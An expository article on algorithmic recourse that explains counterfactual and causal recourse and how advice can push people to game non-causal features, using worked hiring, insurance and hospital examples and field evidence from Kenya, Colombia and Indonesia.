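# Gaming algorithmic recourse through non-causal features, and models restricted to causal features

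## Recourse, predictions and causal features

When an automated system turns down a job applicant, the employer may tell them what to change before applying again. Computer scientists call such a change, or the advice describing it, algorithmic recourse. Most of their examples concern loans, but there are now many in hiring too. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) note in *A Brave New World of Hiring* that AI algorithms widely assess applicants' interview answers.

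*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens candidates for a software engineering job. In the company's past data, the people who got interviews tended to have either a master's degree in the subject or a busy account on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. A rejected applicant could be advised to take the degree or to post more code. Either would change the model's output, and the degree would also teach software engineering. Posting code may teach nothing, because some tools generate daily code submissions automatically, and an applicant who runs one gets the interview without becoming a better engineer. The problem arises because a model can predict well from anything that goes along with skill, while a person who wants to become skilled has to change something that produces it. An obvious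 remedy is to build the model only from features that produce skill, but this reduces accuracy and leaves fewer people with usable advice.

### The target and the prediction

The company wants to know how skilled an engineer the applicant is, but it cannot observe skill when it makes its decision. Skill is the target, written Y. In lending, the target is usually repayment. The company has features, such as degrees and code activity, and a model that uses them to produce a prediction of Y, written Ŷ. It bases its decision only on Ŷ.

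An applicant's action can change the prediction Ŷ, the outcome Y, or both. Recourse tells people how to raise Ŷ. A model's accuracy on past data is poor evidence of what happens to Y when someone tries to raise Ŷ, because it measures how closely Ŷ tracked Y among people who were not acting on advice about the model.

### Counterfactual explanations

Much of the advice in this literature takes the form of a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, during a debate over whether European data protection law gives people a right to have automated decisions explained. They suggested telling people how their circumstances would have had to differ for the decision to change, without explaining the model's inner workings. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused a loan because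 they earned £30,000 and would have approved it if they had earned £45,000.

Write x for a person's features, x′ for an altered set of features, and h(x) = 1 when the model accepts. With c(x, x′) as the cost of the difference between the two, the counterfactual explanation is the solution to

minimise c(x, x′) over x′, subject to h(x′) = 1.

Wachter and her co-authors solved a softer version of this problem. They minimised λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f(x′) is the model's score and y′ is the desired score, and raised the weight λ until the score was close enough to y′. Their distance d sums the changes in all the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies, which favours answers that change only a few features.

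Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that they used no causal model. They thought an accurate one would be very hard to build and even harder to convey to a lay audience, and they wanted explanations to help people understand and contest decisions as well as change them. Omitting the causal model does little harm when someone wants to contest a decision, since a person who learns that income determined the outcome can check whether the bank recorded their income correctly. But the explanations can be useless as advice. In one demonstration, which used a model that predicted law students' grades, the counterfactuals for both of the black students among the five examples combined a higher entrance-exam score with being white. These counterfactuals are good evidence of what the model depends on, but the students cannot act on them because they cannot change their race.

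Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, dealt with this by restricting the search to changes a person can make. They looked for an action a, a list of amounts to add to the features:

minimise cost(a; x) over a in A(x), subject to h(x + a) = 1.

The set A(x) contains the feasible actions for someone with features x. It excludes changing race, getting younger or losing a doctorate, but it allows gaining a doctorate. If no action in the set would change the decision, the person has no recourse under the model. American lenders must already send anyone they refuse credit a notice giving the principal reason, and Ustun and colleagues proposed adding a list of changes that would reverse the decision. One change in their made-up example is going from five credit cards to three. The calculation does not depend on whether cancelling two cards makes a person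 more likely to repay.

### Causal models and interventions

Adding a to x assumes that a person can change one feature without changing the others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, objected that changing one feature often changes others. For example, people who get a pay rise tend to save more. If a model predicts higher crop yields at higher altitudes, a farmer might move a rice paddy 100 metres uphill, but the air there may be a degree colder and the predicted yield no higher.

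To keep track of such knock-on effects they used a structural causal model. This is a list of equations, one for each variable, giving its value as a function of its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything left out:

variable = g(its direct causes, noise).

The equations describe influence in one direction only. If salary appears in the equation for savings, a higher salary raises savings, but a gift to the savings account does not raise the salary. The causal graph has an arrow from every direct cause to its effect. Most work on recourse assumes that the graph has no loops and that the noise terms are independent, meaning that no unrecorded factor influences two of the variables.

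An intervention is an action from outside, which the model represents by replacing an equation. For example, do(savings := $30,000) replaces the equation for savings with that constant and recomputes everything else. Savings no longer respond to salary, but anything that savings influence still responds to them. An additive intervention keeps the old equation and adds an amount to it. That fits a person who borrows from family and keeps saving each month.

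The loan example in Karimi and colleagues shows how to work out the consequences of a change for one individual. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings. The lender accepts applicants whose salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000, and this applicant scores $200,000. A counterfactual explanation would give a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. If people save three tenths of their salary plus some personal amount U, then U for this applicant is $25,000 − $22,500, or $2,500. If U stays fixed and the salary rises to $85,000, savings rise to $25,500 + $2,500, or $28,000. The score is then $85,000 + $140,000, exactly the threshold, so the applicant needs a raise of only $10,000 rather than the $25,000 in the counterfactual explanation.

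### Causal recourse

Causal recourse is the least costly action that the model accepts once the action has had its effects on the other features:

minimise cost(a; x) over feasible a, subject to h(xₐ) = 1.

Here xₐ is the person's feature values after the action and all its consequences. If the consequences are uncertain, the constraint can instead set a minimum probability of acceptance. If no feature influences any other, xₐ is x + a and the problem reduces to the earlier one, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2022) point out in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*.

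Karimi and colleagues proved that the causal version never takes more effort than following a counterfactual explanation, provided that following it is feasible and achieves recourse. They also tested it on German credit records. Under the older method, a 32-year-old man whom the model classed as risky would have had to wait six years, while under theirs he could wait one year and ask for $800 less. Across 50 such people, the older method's advice took on average 39% more effort when the model was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These percentages depend on the causal graph they assumed, the linear equations they fitted to the data, and how they weighed a year's wait against a smaller loan, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

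The causal version also requires knowing how features affect each other, which has limited its use. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the question of which profile would have got the loan from that of which actions would produce that profile. The large majority of the methods it reviewed address only the first question, which can be answered using the model alone.

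For the software company, though, moving from one method to the other does not settle the matter. Y appears in neither problem. Both constraints concern the model's verdict, and an action that secures the verdict without touching skill satisfies them completely. Causal recourse may well tell an applicant to post more code, if that is the cheapest thing that works. (A later variant, improvement-focused recourse, puts the target itself in the constraint.)

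### Causes, effects and hidden common causes

Whether acting on a feature changes Y depends on the direction of the causal arrows between them. A master's degree improves skill, so the arrow runs from the degree to Y, and someone who completes the course becomes a better engineer. A feature can also cause Y indirectly, through a chain of arrows leading from the feature to Y.

In König and colleagues' graph, GitHub activity is an effect of skill. Good programmers publish more code, and because statistical association is symmetric, the model can use activity to predict Y. But the causal influence runs only from skill to activity. Activity does not appear in the equation for skill, so an intervention that replaces the equation for activity does not change skill.

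A feature can also predict the target because something unrecorded influences both. The software company Cornerstone OnDemand analysed about 50,000 people who had taken its online job assessment and then been hired. Those who took it in a browser other than their computer's default, such as Firefox or Chrome, performed better and stayed in their jobs about 15% longer than users of Safari or Internet Explorer, according to Government Executive's *People Who Use Firefox or Chrome Are Better Employees* (2015). Another firm, Evolv, had already found the same pattern among 30,000 employees. It speculated that the choice of browser may indicate an ability to "reach informed decisions", according to SiliconANGLE's *Big Data Says Always Trust an Ex-Con in your Call Center* (2013). If Evolv guessed right, that ability leads people both to change browser and to do well at work, and applicants would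 not gain it by installing Firefox just before the test.

Non-causal features include effects of the target and features that share a hidden cause with it. Podimata also calls them proxies in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*. She gives the example of opening more credit cards, which does not make a person more creditworthy, and contrasts it with studying more, which does make a student a better candidate for admission.

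Real features are not always easy to classify as causal or non-causal. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives two graphs for open-source contributions, which are code that programmers write for public projects. Skill leads people to contribute in the first graph, and contributing makes people skilled in the second. Either would produce a correlation in the company's records, but advice to contribute more improves people only under the second. Probably both happen over the years, and a graph without loops can show this only if it has separate variables for earlier and later skill. Whether a feature counts as causal also depends on how people change it. A count of code submissions goes up whether the applicant spends a year on a hard project or an evening setting up a script, but the two have very different effects on Y.

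### A running example

A small model with made-up numbers avoids that dispute by fixing the arrows in advance. Let X now stand for an applicant's training alone, Y for skill and Z for code activity, all in standardised units with zero as the average:

X = U₁
Y = X + U₂
Z = Y + U₃

The three noise terms are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An applicant is qualified when Y is at least 0, so half of all applicants qualify. Miller and colleagues use the same equations, as do König and colleagues, who apply them to a psychiatric patient's risk of self-harm.

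With the noise held fixed, one more unit of training raises skill by one unit, which in turn raises code activity by one unit. Adding a unit of code activity changes no other variable.

The employer sees X and Z and has to estimate Y. Someone with training x has skill that varies around x with variance 1. Someone with skill y has code activity that varies around y, again with variance 1. So x and z amount to two independent readings of the same skill, equally reliable, and the sensible estimate is their average. Multiplying the two bell curves confirms it. As a function of y,

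exp(−(y − x)²/2) × exp(−(z − y)²/2) is proportional to exp(−(y − (x + z)/2)²),

which is a normal curve with mean (x + z)/2 and variance 1/2. The best full model, the one that uses every predictive feature, is therefore

Ŷ = (X + Z)/2.

Because the curve is symmetric, an applicant has at least a 50% chance of being qualified exactly when Ŷ is 0 or more. The model accepts applicants who meet this threshold, and no other rule based on X and Z is more accurate.

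The full model is right for 83.3% of people, which follows from the correlation between Y and X + Z. Skill (Y) has variance 2. The sum X + Z equals 2X + U₂ + U₃, which has variance 6 and covariance 3 with Y. The correlation is therefore 3/√12, or about 0.866. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 5/6 here.

One applicant in twelve is qualified but rejected by the model, and one in twelve is unqualified but accepted. Since the model rejects half of all applicants, one in six of those it rejects is already qualified and needs only a different prediction. The other five in six need more skill. Yet the model gives training and code activity the same weight, because the weights depend on how much information each feature carries about Y, regardless of the direction of the causal arrows.

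## How an explanation leads people to act on non-causal features

The employer's model gives training and code activity equal weight, but only training makes anyone a better engineer. König and colleagues call an action gaming if it changes the prediction Ŷ without changing the target Y, and improvement if it changes Y itself. They warn that standard recourse methods can encourage gaming by accident. The model learns an association between a non-causal feature and the target. The recourse method searches for the easiest change that would get the applicant accepted, which is often a change to the non-causal feature. The applicant makes the change and is accepted, but Y stays the same. This can happen even when the company gives the advice in good faith and the applicant follows it exactly.

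### Two ways to reach the threshold

A rejected applicant whose training and code activity are both one unit below average has X = −1, Z = −1 and a prediction of Ŷ = −1. Skill among people with this record is normally distributed with mean −1 and variance 1/2. The qualification threshold of zero is therefore √2 standard deviations above the mean, so 7.9% of these people are qualified.

The applicant needs to raise Ŷ by 1. Ŷ is the average of X and Z, so raising code activity, Z, by 2 is enough. No other variable changes, and the company sees X = −1, Z = 1 and a prediction of 0. In its past data, half the people with that record were qualified, because someone who publishes a lot of code despite having little training has probably learned to program some other way. But this applicant published a lot of code because the company advised it. The model's estimate is now 50%, while the applicant's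 real chance of being qualified is still 7.9%.

The other way to be accepted is to raise training by 1, which also raises skill and code activity by 1. The company sees X = 0 and Z = 0, and the prediction is again 0. This time the model's 50% is correct, because the whole curve for the applicant's skill has moved up by one unit.

| | X | Z | Ŷ | Model's estimate of the chance of being qualified | Real chance |
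|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before acting | −1 | −1 | −1 | 8% | 8% |
| After raising Z by 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 8% |
| After raising X by 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

If a unit of training costs c_X and a unit of code activity costs c_Z, the first route costs 2c_Z and the second costs c_X. Causal recourse therefore recommends gaming whenever a unit of code activity costs less than half as much as a unit of training. This cutoff is the same for every rejected applicant, however far below the threshold they are.

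A counterfactual explanation recommends gaming over a wider range of costs than causal recourse does. It leaves out the effect of training on code activity, so both routes appear to need 2 units, and it recommends code activity whenever c_Z is less than c_X. For example, if code activity costs three quarters as much as training, a counterfactual explanation recommends posting code, while causal recourse recommends training.

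If every rejected applicant raised their code activity just enough to reach the threshold, the company would accept them all, and one in six would be qualified, the same share as before. If they all instead trained just enough to reach it, half would be qualified.

### Hidden causes and symptoms

Code activity is an effect of the target. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) gives an example of the other kind of non-causal feature, which shares a hidden cause with the target. An insurer wants to predict how risky a car is to insure. It knows whether the owner is the driver, which affects the risk directly, and whether the car is a minivan. It cannot observe how defensively the person drives. Defensive drivers tend to choose minivans and have fewer accidents, so a model trained on the insurer's records will treat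 a minivan as a sign of low risk, and the resulting advice may be to buy one.

Suppose half of all drivers are defensive and half are careless, and that 80% of the defensive drivers and 20% of the careless ones own minivans. Whatever they drive, defensive drivers have a 5% chance of an accident each year and careless drivers have a 15% chance. Then 80% of minivan owners are defensive, so their average risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15%, or 7%. The average for everyone else is 13%. A careless driver who trades in a hatchback for a minivan lowers their predicted risk from 13% to 7%, but their actual risk is still 15%.

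If an insurer could observe how defensively people drive, knowing who drives a minivan would not improve its predictions. A model that lacks a cause puts weight on visible features correlated with it, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. This bias is harmless, and even useful, for predicting the risk of drivers who chose their cars for reasons unrelated to the model. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) point out in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* that it does more damage once people respond to the model, because they can change the visible feature without changing the hidden one.

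Driving courses are a similar case to open-source contributions. Insurers often charge less to people who have taken one. Shavit and colleagues note that the course may teach people to drive more safely or may only attract drivers who were already responsible. In the second case, an unsafe driver who takes the course gets the discount but remains unsafe.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the clearest example of a feature that is an effect of the target. A hypothetical hospital uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid, based on whether they are vaccinated and whether they have symptoms. In the structural causal model behind the example, half of the visitors are vaccinated, vaccination status correctly indicates infection for 91% of people, and symptoms correctly indicate it for 95%. A logistic regression fitted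 to 2,000 simulated visitors admitted everyone without symptoms and nobody with them, regardless of vaccination.

The example sets the cost of getting vaccinated at 0.5 and the cost of removing symptoms at 0.1. Causal recourse therefore recommends that everyone the model rejected remove their symptoms, for instance by taking cough drops. All of them would then get in, but none would be any less infected. The model's decisions were correct for 95% of these visitors when it rejected them, but after they follow the advice its decisions are correct for only 5%, those who had symptoms without Covid. The example is unrealistic in that its equations leave out time, so getting vaccinated today can undo an existing infection. But cough drops would not cure anyone in a more realistic version either.

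### Why gaming is often cheaper

People usually acquire an effect of the target slowly, but they can skip that process by acting on the effect directly. For example, someone can spend a few minutes installing a script that posts code instead of years becoming a good programmer. Miller and colleagues show that several earlier papers on strategic behaviour in effect assume that an action takes no effort or money at all if it fails to raise the target. Under that assumption, every applicant in the running example would choose to act on code activity.

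The assumption is too strong as a general rule, because how hard a feature is to change does not depend on whether it causes the outcome. Buying a minivan is expensive, and drivers who could meet the insurer's threshold by no longer lending out their cars would probably find that much easier. It would also lower their risk.

But the software that generates the advice usually has no information about how hard each change really is. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) measure the difficulty, or "cost", of a change by an ad hoc distance between the old and new features, and describe this as general practice. The choice of distance can favour gaming. Wachter and her co-authors divided each change by the feature's typical variation. In the running example, code activity varies √3 times as much as training, because it contains three independent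 noise terms and training contains one. Raising code activity by 2 therefore counts as 2/√3, or about 1.15, while raising training by 2 counts as 2. With this distance, the counterfactual explanation for every rejected applicant is to post more code, even if posting code is really harder than studying.

Causal recourse with the same distance recommends training, since one unit of training is enough and has a distance of 1. This is partly luck, because training is the shorter option only because it also changes code activity. If changes to code activity added slightly less to the distance, causal recourse would recommend gaming too.

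Simulations by König and colleagues suggest that explanations easily lead people to act on non-causal features. In one, a model predicts whether a programmer has senior-level skill from their experience, their degree and three figures from their GitHub profile. Only experience and the degree cause skill. For rejected programmers, the recommendations from both counterfactual explanations and causal recourse were only to work on their profiles, for instance by adding more code submissions. The model accepted all of those who did so, but practically none of them reached senior-level skill.

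In this simulation, one extra unit of experience had an assumed cost equal to that of 50,000 code submissions, so both methods' recommendations are unsurprising. A smaller simulation from the same paper is better evidence because every feature cost the same per unit. It had three features, one of them an effect of the target. The model accepted at least 91% of the people who followed the advice, but only 17% to 25% of them ended up qualified.

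When all three features were causes of the target, the share rose to between 41% and 49%. Gaming was impossible in this case, but people who followed the advice still only reached the model's threshold, where they had about an even chance of being qualified. The applicant in the running example who raises training by 1 is in the same position.

### Measuring improvement

Miller and colleagues gave the distinction between gaming and improvement a formal definition. They assume that people know the model f and choose the action a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), the score they get minus the cost of getting it. Call the features they end up with Δ(x, f). The improvement that the model induces is

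I(f) = E[Y_{X:=Δ(x,f)}(X = x)] − E[Y].

In this formula, X stands for all of a person's features. The first term is the average value Y would take if people with features x had changed them to Δ(x, f), with everything else about them held fixed. The second term is the average value of Y if nobody responds. I(f) is therefore the average effect on Y of exposing people to the model. Miller and colleagues say that the model incentivises improvement if I(f) is positive, and gaming otherwise.

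The definition classifies models by an average over the whole population. A model can have a positive I(f) even when most people install a script and only a few take a degree, so the paper also defines I(f; x), which compares the two averages for people who start with features x. The definition also classifies a model that nobody responds to as one that encourages gaming, because its I(f) is zero.

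It would be convenient if one could detect bad incentives by checking whether a model uses non-causal features. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample in the setting of the running example. Their model ignores training and sets each person's score equal to their code activity, f = Z. An applicant who changes training by a and code activity by b pays

½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²),

where C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. The applicant sets both features directly, so the cost covers the whole rise in code activity, including any that the training would have produced anyway. Maximising b minus this cost gives a = −C₁₂ and b = C₁₁. A change in training changes skill by the same amount and a change in code activity does not affect skill, so I(f) = −C₁₂.

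The middle term of the cost describes how the two activities interact. If C₁₂ is negative, doing both costs less than the sum of doing each separately, which economists call complementarity. This might be true of students who can publish their coursework.

Suppose C₁₁ = 1, C₁₂ = −0.5 and C₂₂ = 1.25. The applicant's best response is to raise training by 0.5 and code activity by 1. This has a cost of ½(0.25 − 0.5 + 1.25) = 0.5 and raises the score by 1, for a net gain of 0.5. An applicant who did no extra training would do best by raising code activity by 0.8, for a net gain of 0.4. So applicants train more even though the model puts no weight on training, and I(f) = 0.5.

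The result depends on the sign of C₁₂. Suppose C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1. If C₁₂ = 0, applicants raise code activity by 1 and don't change their training, so I(f) = 0. If C₁₂ = +0.5, they cut training by half a unit so they can post more code. Their skill falls, and I(f) = −0.5.

The example shows that a non-causal feature does not always lead to gaming, but it is not much comfort to a company that has one in its model. The company would have to know whether posting code makes studying easier or harder, and it is unlikely to have data on that. (Miller and colleagues also prove that anyone who can reliably design models with a positive I(f) must already have solved the problem of telling causes from effects.)

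The either-or definition can also obscure actions that do both good and harm. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an insurance customer whose purchase of a new car raises the car's safety rating by 2 points and the insurer's potential loss in an accident by $10,000. Whether the purchase improves the target depends on the size of both effects, but a model that rewards only the safety rating will encourage it either way.

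### Misreporting and rigged explanations

Gaming differs from lying about one's features. In *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Chen and colleagues distinguish misreporting, in which people state false attributes, from recourse, in which they really change them. Under this distinction, gaming counts as recourse. If an applicant claims a master's degree they never took, the employer can find out by asking the university. But if an applicant follows the advice to post more code, their profile is truthful, and checking it would only confirm that the code is there.

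The script that posts code every day is a borderline case of misreporting, since the count is accurate but the activity it suggests never took place. Whether it counts depends on whether the company asked for the number of submissions or for evidence of programming. *To Give or Not to Give?*, by Chen, Estornell and colleagues, points out that explanations can also help people who misreport, especially if those people share their explanations with one another.

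Companies can also manipulate explanations. Slack and colleagues trained models for which the usual search found recourse requiring similar amounts of change for two groups, such as men and women, so the models appeared fair to an auditor. But slightly altering one group's data, such as by adding half a year to a man's age, led the search to recourse that required much less change, up to 20 times less in some tests. The model's owner can deceive the auditor this way regardless of whether applicants' actions improve the target.

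### The objection to the word "gaming"

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the word "gaming" often carries a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever operates the system. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Shady Cultures* shows how much power operators can have to decide what is acceptable, using the example of consultants who help websites rank higher in search results. Search engines generally tolerate these consultants, but they penalise a website or drop it altogether if they think it has gone too far. The limits on acceptable methods keep changing, and the consultants have to keep working out what they are.

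In *When Users Control the Algorithms*, Burrell, Kahn and colleagues (2019) argue that people can have good reasons to manipulate a system that classifies them. They collected 8,875 tweets about Twitter's algorithm between September 2018 and January 2019. Some users urged others to post screenshots of a politician's tweets instead of retweeting them, because they believed that even a critical retweet led Twitter to show the original to more people. Others used code words to keep hostile strangers out of a conversation. Burrell and colleagues regard this kind of control as a matter of dignity as well as usefulness.

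They also draw on the legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky, whose definition of gaming is close to the causal one. Under their definition, people game a system when they change a proxy without changing what it stands for. Someone who pays off a debt to become more creditworthy therefore controls their credit score without gaming it. Bambauer and Zarsky think that people's motives for gaming range from parasitic to noble, and that its benefits can outweigh the loss of accuracy.

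König and colleagues say that gaming may be justified when a model does something morally questionable, but they object to recommending it. If a company promises to accept everyone who follows such advice, it commits itself to decisions it knows are mistaken. If it makes no promise, a newer model may reject applicants even after they put in the effort. In their 2021 paper, they propose giving a separate explanation on request to people who want to challenge a decision. It would describe everything the model depends on, including features that people could game.

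Whether an action changed Y is a question of fact once Y is defined, but the operator usually chooses the definition. The objection is therefore strongest for a system like Twitter's, where it is hard to define a target independently of what the platform wants. It is weaker for the hospital, because whether a visitor is infected matters to other patients. Burrell and colleagues accept that control harms people too. Mobs use the same tactics to harass people, and some groups have less of the knowledge and time that gaming requires.

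In the running example, gaming is easiest to defend for the one in six rejected applicants who are already qualified. A good programmer who keeps their code private can correct the model's mistake by publishing more of it. Their skill does not change, so this counts as gaming under both definitions, yet the company makes the right decision. But the company cannot tell these applicants from the unqualified ones who post the same amount of code, and the unqualified outnumber them five to one.

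## Evidence that people game decision rules they know

The hospital, the insurer and the software company in the examples above are hypothetical, and their applicants always do whatever is easiest. Evidence about real people comes mostly from economists working in poorer countries. Lenders and governments there often cannot check a person's income, so they estimate it from things that are easier to observe, such as phone use or household possessions.

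### Disclosing a formula in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) paid 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi according to what a formula inferred from their phone use. The experiment imitated digital credit, in which a company uses phone data to decide whether to lend someone small sums. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they gave cash to people whose phone use resembled that of, for instance, a high earner.

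Participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as how many calls they made. In some weeks they received the same payment whatever they did, so the researchers could observe their normal behavior. The researchers combined these data with a survey to fit formulas that predicted income, intelligence test performance and other characteristics. They then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had a particular characteristic.

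A random draw determined whether a participant also saw the formula. Those who did got it in plain language, with a calculator that showed how their pay would change if they made more calls or sent fewer texts. In an example from the online appendix of Björkegren and colleagues (2026), the payment started at 200 shillings, fell by 1 shilling for every 10 texts sent and by another shilling for every 10 sent in the evening, and rose by 5 shillings for every 10 calls made. Participants signed up for each week before learning their offer, so the offer did not affect who signed up.

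Anyone who responded to these offers was gaming in the sense used here. They could not misreport, because the app recorded what the phone did, or improve, because the target was a fixed characteristic that the researchers had already measured. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), states that the model leaves out behaviour that causes the outcome.

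The researchers first measured how easily people could change each feature, by paying them for one behaviour at a time. A reward of one US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts that week. The same reward for each person they called during working hours increased the number of people they called in those hours by about 0.5. The individual estimates are imprecise, but the responses as a whole are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

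The researchers used these responses to estimate a cost for each feature. They assumed that changing a feature by an amount d costs a person ½cd², where c is larger for features that are harder to change. Someone who earns b for each extra unit then does best by changing the feature by b/c. Under the formula for income, people earned 0.625 cents per call and lost 0.395 cents per text sent. With estimated values of c of 0.48 for calls and 0.035 for texts, the average person would do best by making 1.3 more calls a week and sending 11 fewer texts.

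Participants who saw the income formula made about 14 more calls a week than usual and sent 17 or 18 fewer texts, both of which the formula rewarded. Those who did not see it did the opposite, making about 5 fewer calls and sending 12 more texts. None of these four changes is statistically significant by itself, but across all the characteristics, 75% of the estimated changes were in the rewarded direction when people could see the formula, compared with 38% when they could not. People who know only what a model predicts apparently have a poor idea of how to influence it.

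The researchers also tested a formula designed to withstand gaming. The table shows the typical error in dollars for all the characteristics together. The error is the gap between what a participant received and what they should have received given their actual characteristics.

| | Ordinary formula | Formula adjusted for gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks with no reward for changing behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
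| Prediction for a disclosed formula | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual result, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual result, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary formula raised its error by 23%, give or take about 12 percentage points. This is good evidence that disclosure caused the loss of accuracy, because the people who saw the formula were chosen at random.

The size of the effect is less certain to hold in other settings. For income alone, disclosure raised the prediction error from $3.55 to $3.68, a difference well within the margin of error. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so there was little accuracy to lose. The overall figure of 23% also includes targets that phone data can predict far better, such as how many texts a person had sent in an earlier week. A formula that predicts well puts more weight on its features, so people gain more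 by changing them, which probably accounts for much of the 23%.

### Why uneven gaming does the damage

If everyone made ten extra calls, the researchers could restore the formula's accuracy by subtracting a constant from every score. But people differ in how easily they can change their behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of this ability finds it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Once people respond to the formula, a high score may reflect a high income or skill at gaming the formula.

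The adjusted formula takes these responses into account in advance. With one feature x, an ordinary regression chooses a constant a and a weight b to minimise the average of

(y − a − bx)².

The adjusted version instead minimises the average of

(y − a − b(x + b/c))²,

where c varies from person to person. A larger weight now has a drawback, because it makes people change the feature more. For income, the adjusted formula kept most of the weight on calls but cut the weight on texts sent by nearly three quarters. It dropped texts received and used evening texts instead, which were somewhat harder to change. Across all the characteristics together, the adjusted formula's error when disclosed was 9.3% higher than the ordinary formula's error when hidden.

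This approach sorts features by how hard they are to change, whether or not they cause the target. The adjusted formula could therefore still use calls and texts, while a causal-only model would have had almost no features to use. Few of the things a phone records determine its owner's income or intelligence.

However, it depends on good estimates of c, which people are not very good at guessing. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and survey staff, to predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards for different kinds of phone use. The costs implied by their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Someone who guesses a cost function for a recourse method may be no more accurate.

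Gaming can also make predictions more accurate if it is easiest for the people the decision-maker wants to select. If skilled engineers could publish extra code in an hour and everyone else needed a month, rewarding published code would separate the two groups more clearly than before, whereas a script that anyone can install does not have this effect.

### A leaked formula in Colombia

In the 1990s Colombia began scoring households by poverty to decide who would get state aid. Interviewers asked about each family's home, utilities, education and income, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 for the poorest to 100. City families scoring 47 or less could receive subsidised health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined interview records from 1994 to 2003 covering about 18 million people in urban areas.

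The central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet some time after July 1997. From 1998 on, many more people scored just below the limit of 47 than just above it, and this gap grew over the following years. Camacho and Conover found no such gap in scores they calculated from national household surveys, where a low score brought no benefit.

The records suggest that most of the people responsible were officials rather than applicants. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of other families interviewed in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below the limit, compared with about half of the respondents to a 1993 national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with roughly 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31. When Camacho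 and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched, so whoever falsified the records had usually changed the answers and let the official software calculate the score. Some families also reportedly hid their possessions or borrowed children.

This was therefore mostly misreporting, and the families' circumstances did not change. Björkegren and colleagues cite an estimate from the published article that the manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

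No experiment varied the disclosure. Officials across the country received the formula at around the same time, so some other change in 1998 could have produced the jump. Camacho and Conover considered economic conditions and better targeting of poor neighbourhoods, but neither would produce a jump at exactly 47. They also found that the jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which fits their explanation that politicians lowered scores to win votes. The published article, Camacho and Conover (2011), describes this as corruption.

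Before the formula came out, local politicians used the system differently. Many people believed that anyone interviewed would get benefits, and the number of interviews rose sharply before the 1997 elections. That pattern disappeared after 1998, as people learned that they needed a low score. In both periods, the manipulation depended on what people believed the rule was.

### Televisions in Indonesia

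Indonesia uses a similar system but keeps the formula secret. Every few years, interviewers ask about 25 million households what they own, and the government uses the answers to predict which households are poor. For *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (2020), Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues arranged for the 2015 questionnaire to differ between provinces. In a randomly chosen half of the 34 provinces, interviewers asked whether the household had a flat-screen television, and in the others they asked how many rooms the home had. A second random draw determined whether they asked about mobile phone SIM cards or toilets.

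About six months later, the government asked nearly 300,000 households across the country about all four things in a separate survey. In the provinces where the first questionnaire had included a question about televisions, households were 15% less likely to report owning one, a drop of 1.7 percentage points from a base of about 11%. The government did not use this second survey to allocate benefits, so households were apparently cautious even where the answer could not affect them.

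Banerjee and colleagues calculated that television sales in those provinces would have had to fall by 61% to explain the change in reported ownership. Data from a market research firm that covered 85% to 90% of the market showed no fall, and the researchers ruled out a fall of more than about 4%. They concluded that at least 96% of the change was in what people reported rather than in what they owned. A year later, the difference in reported ownership had disappeared.

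The experiment randomised which possessions people had reason to think mattered, but did not disclose how much each one counted. The government used none of the four new answers in its final formula. The other three questions had no detectable effect on what households reported. Interviewers could see rooms and toilets, while a family could hide a television under a cloth. A television was also probably the best thing to hide, since only about one household in nine had one. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that, if the formula had included televisions, hiding one would have raised many households' chances of qualifying by 12 percentage points.

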